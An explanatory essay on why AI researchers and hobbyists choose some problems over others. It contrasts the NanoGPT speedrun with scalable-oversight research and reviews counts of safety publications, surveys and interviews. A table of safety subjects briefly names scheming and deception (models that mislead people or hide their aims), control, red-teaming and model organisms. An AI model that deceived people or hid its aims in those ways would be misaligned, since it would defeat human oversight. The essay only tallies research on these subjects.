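# What draws researchers and volunteers to some AI problems over others

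## How researchers come to choose their problems

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question to work on next. In artificial intelligence (AI), the people making this decision include professors, company engineers, students and hobbyists. Many say they prefer work that is interesting, gives quick results and earns credit from peers. If they do choose this way, some problems will be neglected, meaning that they get less effort than their importance and the chance of progress would justify. People who worry about harm from AI suspect that safety has many neglected problems. Safety papers are a small share of AI publications, but this does not prove neglect.

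### Who chooses, and how freely

Academics have, in principle, the most freedom to choose their problems, but a funder has to pay for the work, a doctoral student has to be able to finish it within a degree, and the university has to own or rent the computers. Many doctoral students take their first topic from a supervisor, and they tend to stay with it because they would lose time, output and standing by moving to a new one.

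Company researchers mostly work toward goals that managers have set. They choose which employer and team to join, and then which fix to try or which experiment to run next. The choice of employer matters a good deal in AI. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, described companies hiring people with doctorates so quickly that others in the field feared for the universities.

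Hobbyists answer to nobody, so only their free time, money and skills limit what they work on. Their choices therefore come closer than most to intrinsic motivation, which is doing a task for its own sake. A hobbyist may still hope for a job or a reputation, which are extrinsic motives, like pay.

### Oppenheimer and Hinton on sweetness

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known statement of the idea that a problem's appeal can override other concerns. On 13 April 1954, while defending his security clearance before a board of the US Atomic Energy Commission, he said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," and added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He used the word "sweet" again three days later. Polenberg (2002) records both remarks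 in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, his edition of the transcript. The typed record is good but not flawless evidence, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* mentions a claim that it misreports another of his lines.

In 1949 Oppenheimer sat on a committee that opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly because the design at the time looked unlikely to work and would have used up material for ordinary atomic bombs. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which Oppenheimer called "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The sweetness he had in mind included the knowledge that the bomb would work, as well as the pleasure of an elegant idea that the remark is usually taken to describe. He was also speaking to a board that doubted his loyalty and wanted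 to know why he had first resisted the weapon, and a technical explanation may have suited him better than a moral one.

Geoffrey Hinton used the same word sixty-one years later, in 2015. Hinton, who worked for Google at the time, is one of the main developers of deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns patterns from large amounts of data. At a Royal Society meeting in London, he told Bostrom that he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian overheard the reply and reported it in The New Yorker as an echo of Oppenheimer.

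Hinton's admission is easier to believe because it was unflattering and he chose not to use the usual arguments, which were available to him. But he may have been borrowing a famous phrase, in which case the two statements are not independent. He also said in the same conversation that he expected AI no sooner than 2070, so part of the harm he was weighing against discovery was half a century away. And people remember these two men partly for such remarks, while a scientist who quietly dropped an attractive problem for reasons of conscience would leave nothing to quote. The remarks show that a problem's appeal can outweigh a serious researcher's misgivings, but not how often it does.

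### One hobbyist, two projects

Take a programmer with a day job, some savings and free evenings who wants to do something in AI. One project open to her is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model quickly. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, set the task: using eight Nvidia H100 processors, train a neural network until its loss on a fixed sample of web text is no higher than 3.28. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a text of N tokens it is

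L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Since e^3.28 is about 27, a model at the target is on average as unsure as someone choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Entrants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. The speedrun is a benchmark, a shared test with a score on which people rank methods or models, and here the score is a time. The starting program needed 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, by which point the time was down to 1.43 minutes.

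In her other project, she asks whether a given method of supervising AI would still work on systems more able than their supervisors. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) posed an early version of this question in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Under the name scalable oversight, they asked how designers can keep a system to an objective that is impractical to check often. Their example was a cleaning robot that should throw out sweet wrappers but put aside mobile phones. It could ask people in the office whether they had lost anything, but not every few minutes. The problem is worse when the system is more able than its supervisor, because the supervisor may be unable to judge the work at all.

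She could build a stand-in for that situation. She might let people with no medical training supervise a model on medical questions, say, and then have doctors mark the answers. That would give her a score for the stand-in. The question she started with has no score, because scoring requires somebody who knows the right answer. (Parts of mathematics are an exception, since a computer can check a formal proof that no supervisor could have found.)

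Both projects are interesting, though tastes differ. One METR researcher, with help from an AI coding tool, graded every speedrun record by how deep its idea was. The ideas ranged from moving to a newer version of a software library to Muon, a new optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the model) that the makers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. On METR's grading, shallow and moderate ideas gave a speedup of about 21 times out of the total of 31, so a newcomer can contribute without a great idea. The supervision question is at least as deep, but it is hard for a newcomer to see which part of it they could make progress on. This matters because task appeal, the quality that makes a problem attractive to work on for its own sake, includes clear scope and visible progress as well as interest.

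The projects differ most in feedback time, or how long it takes to learn whether an attempt worked. A timed run of the speedrun now lasts under two minutes, so our programmer can throw out a bad idea the same evening. An official record takes longer, because Jordan asks for enough repeat runs to show at the 1 per cent significance level that the average loss meets the target. One real hobbyist, in a post on the forum LessWrong called *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months* ("wr" is world record), wrote that the appeal of this kind of work was that "the system immediately tells you when your next idea sucks". The hobbyist did not work in AI, had no friends or colleagues who did, and had been looking at language models in spare time for six months, and in that time came up with most of the ideas behind a 20 per cent cut in the record.

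A reader of the post replied that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, is hard largely because it has no such signal. If researchers knew that raising a certain number was good for alignment, they could work on raising it. This is one person's opinion on a forum, but it fits the supervision project well, since our programmer could finish a stand-in experiment and remain unsure for years whether the result carries over.

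The speedrun also has a slow question behind its quick one, namely whether the tricks help with models as large as those companies sell. Jordan concedes that some of them probably don't, but offers partial reassurance from a test on a model about twelve times larger, which matched an existing model's performance for $233, compared with $576 under the earlier recipe. A speedrun entrant can get the record without settling the slow question, whereas other researchers will ask about the supervision project's slow question first.

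Setting a record earns public credit. Jordan keeps a public table of records with the contributors' names, invites anyone who sets one to post it and "vacuum up all the clout", and promises to repost it. Academic attention followed when *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), a NeurIPS conference paper, turned the record history into 19 tasks for AI agents. Nobody keeps a comparable table for the supervision question. To earn credit there, our programmer has to persuade other people that her stand-in resembles the real case, and they may reasonably disagree.

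Credit also depends on the audience. Many of LessWrong's readers worry about AI risk, and one of them objected to the hobbyist's post, arguing that the forum should not help advance open work on AI abilities at all. By that standard, the quality of the post counted against publishing it. The hobbyist thought the objection was overblown, because the ideas were "pretty surface level" and the large laboratories were surely well ahead of them.

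The speedrun has become cheap to try. Willison (2026) passed on an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matching GPT-2, a language model that cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, now takes about three hours and $73 on eight H100s. At that hourly price, a single 1.43-minute speedrun costs about 60 cents. Setting a record costs much more. METR (2026) later put the human labour behind each further 1 per cent of improvement at very roughly $2,500, and the LessWrong hobbyist joked about a thinner bank account. The automatic score suits AI agents as well as hobbyists, and the company Prime Intellect has since entered some. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that its agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and beat the human baseline on a related track, needing 2,930 training steps where people had needed 2,990.

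The supervision project can begin with a notebook and no computer. It becomes expensive later, when it requires access to strong models and people paid to play supervisor and expert. It also requires more preparation than the speedrun, which comes with a working program and a list of everything that has beaten the previous best. Our programmer would have to spend months reading before she knew what was worth trying on supervision.

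### Capabilities research and safety research

The speedrun is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. The supervision project is safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers define safety differently. Amodei and colleagues confined their paper to accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and left privacy, security, fairness and economic effects to others. A count of safety papers under that definition will be smaller than one that includes deliberate misuse.

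The two kinds of research also overlap, as in the speedrun. METR studies its records to learn how far AI agents can speed up AI research, which people concerned with safety badly want to know. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The people who submitted them were trying to train a model faster, but they also supplied data for a safety question. The totals for each kind of research therefore depend on whether a count classifies such work by its topic or by how others use it.

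### Four claims, and what could support them

The common account of how people choose AI problems combines four claims, each of which can be true or false separately. The first is that people put more work into problems that they enjoy and can see themselves solving. The second is that the community's rewards, such as publications, jobs and reputation, strengthen this pull. The third is that safety work differs from other AI research in these ways. Our programmer's two projects can't establish this, because they were chosen to be far apart and some safety work does have a quick score. The fourth is that funders and institutions can steer people toward neglected problems. Appeal might draw effort throughout AI, for example, but if safety were as appealing as other AI research, something else would have to explain any neglect. Or safety might differ in all these ways, and a modest grant might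 still be enough to bring people in.

Counts of papers, people or money show what people choose to work on (revealed preference), but not why. They can also mislead about effort. The speedrun's table, as METR points out, lists only the ideas that worked, so it omits everyone who tried and gave up. Surveys and interviews record what people say they would choose (stated preference) and their reasons, but people can be wrong about their reasons or prefer to give respectable ones. An economic model can show that sensible individual choices would together leave some problems neglected under certain assumptions, such as that people search where results are easy to see (the streetlight effect), but somebody still has to check those assumptions.

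Experiments give the best evidence about cause. By assigning people at random to different tasks or rewards, researchers can rule out a selection effect, which is a difference caused by who joined each group rather than by what happened to them there. But the tasks tend to be small, and many of the best experiments have nothing to do with AI. Case histories follow a real prize or a real change of field over years, usually without a comparison group. If our programmer picks the speedrun, researchers can count her record and survey her about her reasons. To learn whether the missing score kept her away from the supervision question, they would have to give a score for that question to a random half of the hobbyists like her and see how many switched to it.

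## Publication counts of safety and other AI research

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, present much of their best work at conferences, where anonymous reviewers judge each submission. Three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions, and an accepted paper helps its authors find jobs and grants. The lists of accepted papers therefore reflect both what people chose to work on and what reviewers chose to accept, and nobody can separate the two from the lists alone.

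### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026, a team on LessWrong published *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (ML is machine learning), a count of the safety papers in these lists. The team gave a large language model the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and had it put each paper into one of four classes. The safety class covered risks from the most capable models and from models whose goals differ from what people intended. The second class covered truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, the third covered ethics and fairness, and the fourth, called general capabilities, included everything else. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, into the safety class.

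| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place, but its papers will probably not change the 8.3 per cent figure much, because the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers.

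The team describes the rise as roughly 25-fold, but that figure depends on the nine papers counted in 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the rise was only about 12-fold. The figures for later years are more reliable. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers more than tripled, while the number of accepted papers grew by about a third. The conferences accepted 9,278 more papers in 2026 than in 2019, and about nine in ten of the additional papers were on topics other than safety.

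A model that reads only titles and abstracts sorts papers by how their authors describe them. Someone who makes an image classifier harder to fool can present the work as safety or as better performance, and has more reason to call it safety when safety is in fashion. Some of the rise could therefore be relabelling. The team gives no error rate for the sorting, but it has published its instructions and the model's reasoning on every safety paper, so sceptics can check each one. It also acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between safety research and work on truthfulness, explainability and fairness.

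Methods can also move between safety and other AI research. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a safety technique. People compare a model's answers, and the model is trained toward the kind they prefer. By a rough count in *A genealogy of AI safety*, another LessWrong post, preprints on RLHF (papers posted online, often before any review) rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because the method had become standard practice and was no longer a safety topic. Counting all of that work as safety research would give a much larger total than the conference team's.

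The conference count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where the team itself says a large part of safety research appears. The count is better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research there is.

### Subjects within safety

The team then had the model assign each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. The 11 subjects in the table below cover 94 per cent of the papers.

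| Subject | What the researchers try to do | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find out what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep models working on inputs that someone designed to fool them | 298 | 12.8% |
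| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its failures | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help to cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
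| Agent foundations | Work out a theory of goal-directed agents | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if its aims were bad | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | Build misbehaving models in order to study them | 5 | 0.2% |

Interpretability and alignment training together make up almost half of the total. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023, for reasons that researchers dispute. The hobbyist's supervision project would fall under scalable oversight, which has 164 papers. That is 0.3 per cent of all the papers the conferences accepted, but more than twice the combined count for scheming, agent foundations, control and model organisms.

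The smallest counts may understate current work on those subjects. Each paper is counted under one subject, so a paper on detecting deception from a model's internals may be counted under interpretability, the larger subject, instead of deception. Deception's total is also lower because hardly any research on it existed in the early years. Control has only nine conference papers, but more than a few dozen people may work on it, since some may publish elsewhere.

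*A genealogy of AI safety*, which tracks events in the history of the field instead of papers, gives a second, independent sign that theoretical work has a small share. Foundations and strategy made up 67 per cent of the events in 2005–2013 and 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. Because the field grew fast, the amount of theoretical work may have held steady or even increased.

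Counting papers also gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. The LessWrong team had the model score how centrally each paper dealt with safety. The team also wanted to score relevance to extreme risks, but found that language models judge this badly and that human judgements sometimes contradict each other. A subject with 657 papers therefore may not have more useful results than one with 27.

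### Who writes the safety papers

To find out who was behind the papers, the team searched their first pages and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one, or 16 per cent. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but their share fell because about 85 per cent of the growth came from papers with no link to the list.

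This is evidence against the view that people work on safety only when a safety funder pays them. The team suggests that funders should now try to improve the work of researchers who are already interested, as well as recruit more.

The finding is weaker evidence about motives. An outside researcher may have found language models interesting to analyse, seen reviewers rewarding safety papers, or worried about AI for years at a university that isn't on the list. The team estimates that the search also missed about 10 per cent of affiliations, but including them would raise the 2026 figure only to 17 or 18 per cent. Groups that the team did not think to list could affect the figure more.

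Among the listed organisations, the fellowship programme MATS led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42), but the team counted Mila more generously than the companies. If papers with at least one affiliated author are counted, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of the most papers, 120, though this is only about 5 per cent of the safety papers. The next largest funder by this count appears in 10.

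### Georgetown's 2 per cent and other definitions

Before the conference count, people often cited a figure from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles released between 2017 and 2022, about 2 per cent of all AI research. The yearly number grew by 315 per cent over the period. An update a year later, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, again about 2 per cent. The repeated 2 per cent is weak evidence that safety's share stood still, because the two periods overlap by five years and ETO rounds the figure.

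The 2 per cent and 8.3 per cent figures measure different things, so they do not show that safety's share has quadrupled. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes explainability, bias, fairness and the testing of systems in use, much of which the LessWrong team put into other classes. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by this definition, and ETO then trained a classifier using keyword rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time. ETO calls the results estimates and the definition broad by design. It also warns that articles which mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research are less likely to qualify, which would exclude some of the early theoretical work on safety.

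The two teams' comparison totals differ even more. ETO compared its safety articles with all English-language AI articles in a database of hundreds of millions of publications, while the LessWrong team compared its safety papers with the output of three selective conferences. For 2019 to 2022, the four years that both cover, the conference figures give 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7 per cent, whereas ETO's method gives 2 per cent for roughly the same period. The 8.3 per cent for 2026 is therefore best compared with the earlier rows of the same table.

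Roytburg and Miller (2026) defined safety research differently again in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, then had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers, or 6.3 per cent. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. The safety-only papers make up about 3 per cent of all those searched, even though three of the twelve conferences specialise in safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in who works with whom, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. A researcher's colleagues may therefore influence which kind of harm she studies, though people may also choose colleagues who share their concerns.

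ETO's data also provide some evidence about whether safety work earns recognition from other researchers. In its first report, the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In the update, the figures were 28 and 16. These averages suggest that safety research does not bring less recognition. But a few famous papers can raise an average, and researchers at well-known American universities and companies write many of the safety articles. They might have received just as many citations for work on another subject.

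The share of safety research also differs between countries. Semafor, reporting on the ETO study in 2024, said that safety made up 5 per cent of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 and 1 per cent of those by Chinese authors. The appeal of the problems alone does not easily explain a fivefold gap between two groups facing much the same problems. Funding and local institutions probably contribute, and so may the data, since ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. The gap may also be closing. In the table for 2019 to 2024 in ETO's *AI safety*, Chinese safety articles grew by 365 per cent and American ones by 66 per cent.

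### Companies and universities

In *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) compared five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) and classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. Their definition of such work covers a product's whole life, including after its release. They divided credit for joint papers among institutions in proportion to how many authors each had.

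In the working-paper version of April 2025, Strauss and colleagues put 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities' papers in the broad safety and reliability group. The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while university researchers gave far more attention to ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about harm to people who already use AI. They searched titles and abstracts for words about medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and similar subjects, and found them in only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. Six company papers and 16 university papers covered behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter the user). None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

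The companies neglected some of these subjects more than others. They published 24 papers on hallucinations and other errors, compared with the universities' 28, despite writing fewer than half as many papers overall. Adjusted for total output, that is twice the universities' rate. On misinformation, they published 8 papers to the universities' 53, about a third of the universities' rate. This pattern is consistent with companies mostly studying the faults that annoy customers, and Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a preoccupation with extreme future risks.

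They also give another explanation for part of the gap. Only the companies have records of how people use their products, so a university researcher who wants to study chatbot addiction may have no data. The keyword search is also crude. Its medical terms included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", and it could miss a paper that described the same subject in other words.

None of these figures include research that companies keep private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) has the same limitation. It covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about making better use of human feedback and 24 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. Only one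 paper was about model organisms, and none were about control. The researchers issued a correction because an error in the code had left some relevant papers out of the first version.

Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why a company might not publish safety work. The method may also make models more capable, which would help a competitor, or it may show attackers what they have to get around. Staff may also not want to spend the time writing a paper. These reasons apply more to some subjects than others. The group considers mechanistic interpretability relatively harmless to publish but thinks some robustness work is safer kept secret. Interpretability could therefore make up a larger share of the companies' published research than of all the research they do. The conference totals could have the same bias because they include many papers with company authors.

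### Concentration in AI research generally

Other AI researchers also crowd into a few subjects. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. A dataset is often the core of a benchmark because it holds the examples on which everyone trains and tests. The study covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or judging whether a review is positive.

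For each task, Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers spread their work over the available datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. If researchers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and there were n datasets, the coefficient (with a correction for small samples) is

G = [n / (n − 1)] × [Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)].

It is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. Suppose researchers used a task's three datasets seven times, twice and once. The differences between these counts are 5, 6 and 1, and the double sum includes each difference twice, which gives 24. Dividing by 2 × 3 × 10 gives 0.4, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 0.6.

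That was the median for all tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. The trend was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on how they set up the statistical analysis. They also found that in most tasks the majority of papers used datasets built for a different task, and that a handful of elite institutions had introduced the dominant datasets.

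Researchers have good reasons to use a well-known dataset. They don't have to build it, reviewers recognise it, and a higher score on it is easy to explain. Koch and colleagues point out that shared tests also help the field, because they let people without much money take part and make results easy to compare. But methods may improve on the test without improving in the real world. Building a new dataset takes a lot of labour and earns less credit than inventing a new method. The figures are consistent with the idea that rewards draw people to problems that already have a way to score results. They don't prove it, since researchers could also converge on a dataset because it is the best one, and papers that use the same images can still address different questions. The data also end in 2020, before chatbots changed what most of the field works on.

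Topics show what people study more directly than datasets do. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) analysed the text of AI preprints and concluded that the variety of their themes had stopped growing, and that research with company involvement covered a narrower range than academic research. *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* (Frank, 2019) summarised a study of sixty years of AI publications in which scientific influence was also becoming less diverse, as companies replaced universities at the centre of the field. Both papers describe the years before large language models became dominant, and neither can show whether researchers followed the companies' money, their computers or their successes.

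The largest count of this kind covers people who use AI rather than people who build it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics, but excludes computer science and mathematics. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods, from older statistical techniques to chatbots.

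To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI. Papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, so more people were working from one result without building on each other's work. But individual scientists who used AI published about three times as much as those who didn't, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

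The contraction is small. Hao and colleagues looked into its cause and found that scientists used AI more on topics with more available data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much scientists used AI on it. This resembles the streetlight effect, but the study didn't measure where the better answers were, and some may have been in the data-rich areas.

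Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more ambitious to begin with, though their advantage in output remained when the study compared people with similar early careers. Publication counts also don't show why researchers choose a subject, since a biologist who moves to one with plenty of data may enjoy it or may only want the citations.

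## What AI researchers say about choosing problems

Several teams have asked AI researchers about their priorities. Most asked what the field should work on, and few asked what the researchers themselves wanted to work on. The answers can differ a good deal, because someone can sincerely want more safety research and expect others to do it.

### Model work and data work

The most detailed interviews about unpopular work in AI come from outside the kind of safety research discussed so far. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who apply AI where mistakes can hurt someone, as in cancer diagnosis, farming, road safety and lending. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the USA and 14 in East and West African countries. The interviews took place by video or phone between May and July 2020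 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

Model work on such a project means designing, training and adjusting the model. Data work means collecting and labelling the examples the model learns from, correcting mistakes and recording where the data came from.

Comparing model work with data work is a good test of task appeal because both serve the same goal. An engineer who wants to detect eye disease needs a good model and good photographs, and she can see this without holding any view about the future of AI. Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners knew how much data quality mattered and cared about the people their systems would affect, so doubt about the importance of data doesn't explain why they preferred model work. People who avoid safety research, by contrast, may simply doubt that the risk is real.

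The practitioners nevertheless described data work as slow, hard to track and poorly rewarded. One of them, who worked on healthcare in India, made the remark in the paper's title. They said models brought prestige because a new model could become a publication, and cited publications helped people get AI jobs and research residencies. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for collecting and labelling data, especially in India and Africa, but still expected excellent results. Some practitioners responded by tuning their models to look good in demonstrations.

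The practitioners' comments about pay were mostly about the nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers who collected data on top of their usual jobs. One startup founder recalled a community health worker in India who had stopped being careful with the data because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month either way. Paying people for data did not always solve the problem. The practitioners reported a few cases in which workers paid by the task made up data, and others in which high payments led workers to collect so much of one kind of data that they skewed the dataset.

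Feedback on data work is also slow. A model gets an accuracy score as soon as someone tests it, but the practitioners had no standard measure of data quality and usually judged their data by the score of the whole system. One group of eye-disease models trained on clean images failed in use when the pictures had small specks of dust on them. In road safety, a system could stop detecting traffic violations if a camera moved slightly in bad weather. Such problems took up to two or three years to appear, which might have left the person who prepared the data little chance to learn from the mistake.

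Sambasivan and colleagues called such a failure a data cascade, meaning a series of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data and gets worse over time. Of the 53 practitioners, 92 per cent had experienced at least one and 45.3 per cent two or more. The researchers traced the cascades to four sources.

| Source of the failure | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | USA (16) |
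|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in use that differed from the training data | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject, such as medicine | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards for the people involved | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor records of how the data were collected | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The 92 per cent measures how common data failures were, not how many people avoid data work. Only the third row is directly about rewards, and the conflicts there were largely between the AI teams and the people who collected data for them. The African figure in that row represents eight people. The practitioners gave other reasons for the failures too. Their university courses had used small, clean datasets prepared by others, while 74 per cent of them had to collect data from scratch at work. Since the interviews were about data, with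 no matching count of failures caused by models, it isn't surprising that nearly everyone with several years' experience could remember a data failure.

The sample was also far from random. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited participants through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts. More than half worked at startups, 17 were founders, and 45 were men. The team couldn't watch anyone at work because of the pandemic, so the findings depend on what people chose to tell researchers from Google. Practitioners are probably right that a paper on a new model helps with a job application, because they have seen it happen. They are less reliable on why colleagues prefer model work, and someone who says that everyone else prefers it may prefer it too.

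The interviews therefore support the claim that people put less effort into important work when it is tedious, slow to give results and poorly rewarded. They can't show how much each factor contributes. A better test would be to give data work more credit and see whether people still avoid it. NeurIPS has since taken a step in that direction by creating a track for dataset papers. The interviews predate both that track and ChatGPT, so the complaints about credit may be out of date.

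### What researchers think their colleagues value

Researchers have to guess what their colleagues will reward, and they can guess wrong. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues tested this by surveying researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in May and June of that year. They asked researchers whether they agreed with about 30 statements, such as "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks", and then asked each person to predict how many others would agree.

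The respondents greatly overestimated how useful their colleagues thought benchmarks were. They also greatly overestimated how many people believed that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, an idea that a large majority rejected. They greatly underestimated how many colleagues wanted to make more use of neighbouring subjects such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, the largest group chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, although respondents had expected more hardware and data to get the most support.

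Michael and colleagues explain why such mistakes could affect what people study. A junior researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers not to value it. If she is wrong about the reviewers, the topic is neglected even though many people in the field would welcome work on it. A survey of opinions can't show how often this happens, because that would require a record of the topics people had considered and dropped.

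It is also possible that the predictions were right about the field but the respondents were not typical of it. The team counted 6,323 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them, about 5 per cent, completed the survey, which was advertised on Twitter and through personal contacts, among other places. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of the members of the field's main professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8 per cent of respondents and 26 per cent of members. If researchers tired of benchmarks were keener to fill in a survey about the field's controversies, the respondents would have seemed to misjudge their colleagues even if their predictions were accurate.

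The respondents' answers fit poorly with some of their own work. Most agreed that a majority of the research published in their field was of dubious scientific value, yet 89 per cent described their own job as oriented toward publication. They may have thought that their own papers were among the good ones, and they may also have felt that they had little choice. Some of the researchers who concentrated on a few datasets in Koch and colleagues' study may have felt they had little choice too.

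### Support for more safety research

In recent surveys, most AI researchers wanted more work on safety. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. The figure was about 70 per cent in the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which had 2,778 respondents. In a post quoted by DailyAI, AI Impacts said at the time that the share answering "much more" had grown a great deal since 2016.

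*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of 524 authors from the top conferences, also found that a strong majority favoured prioritising safety research. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but objected less to other military work, such as planning supplies.

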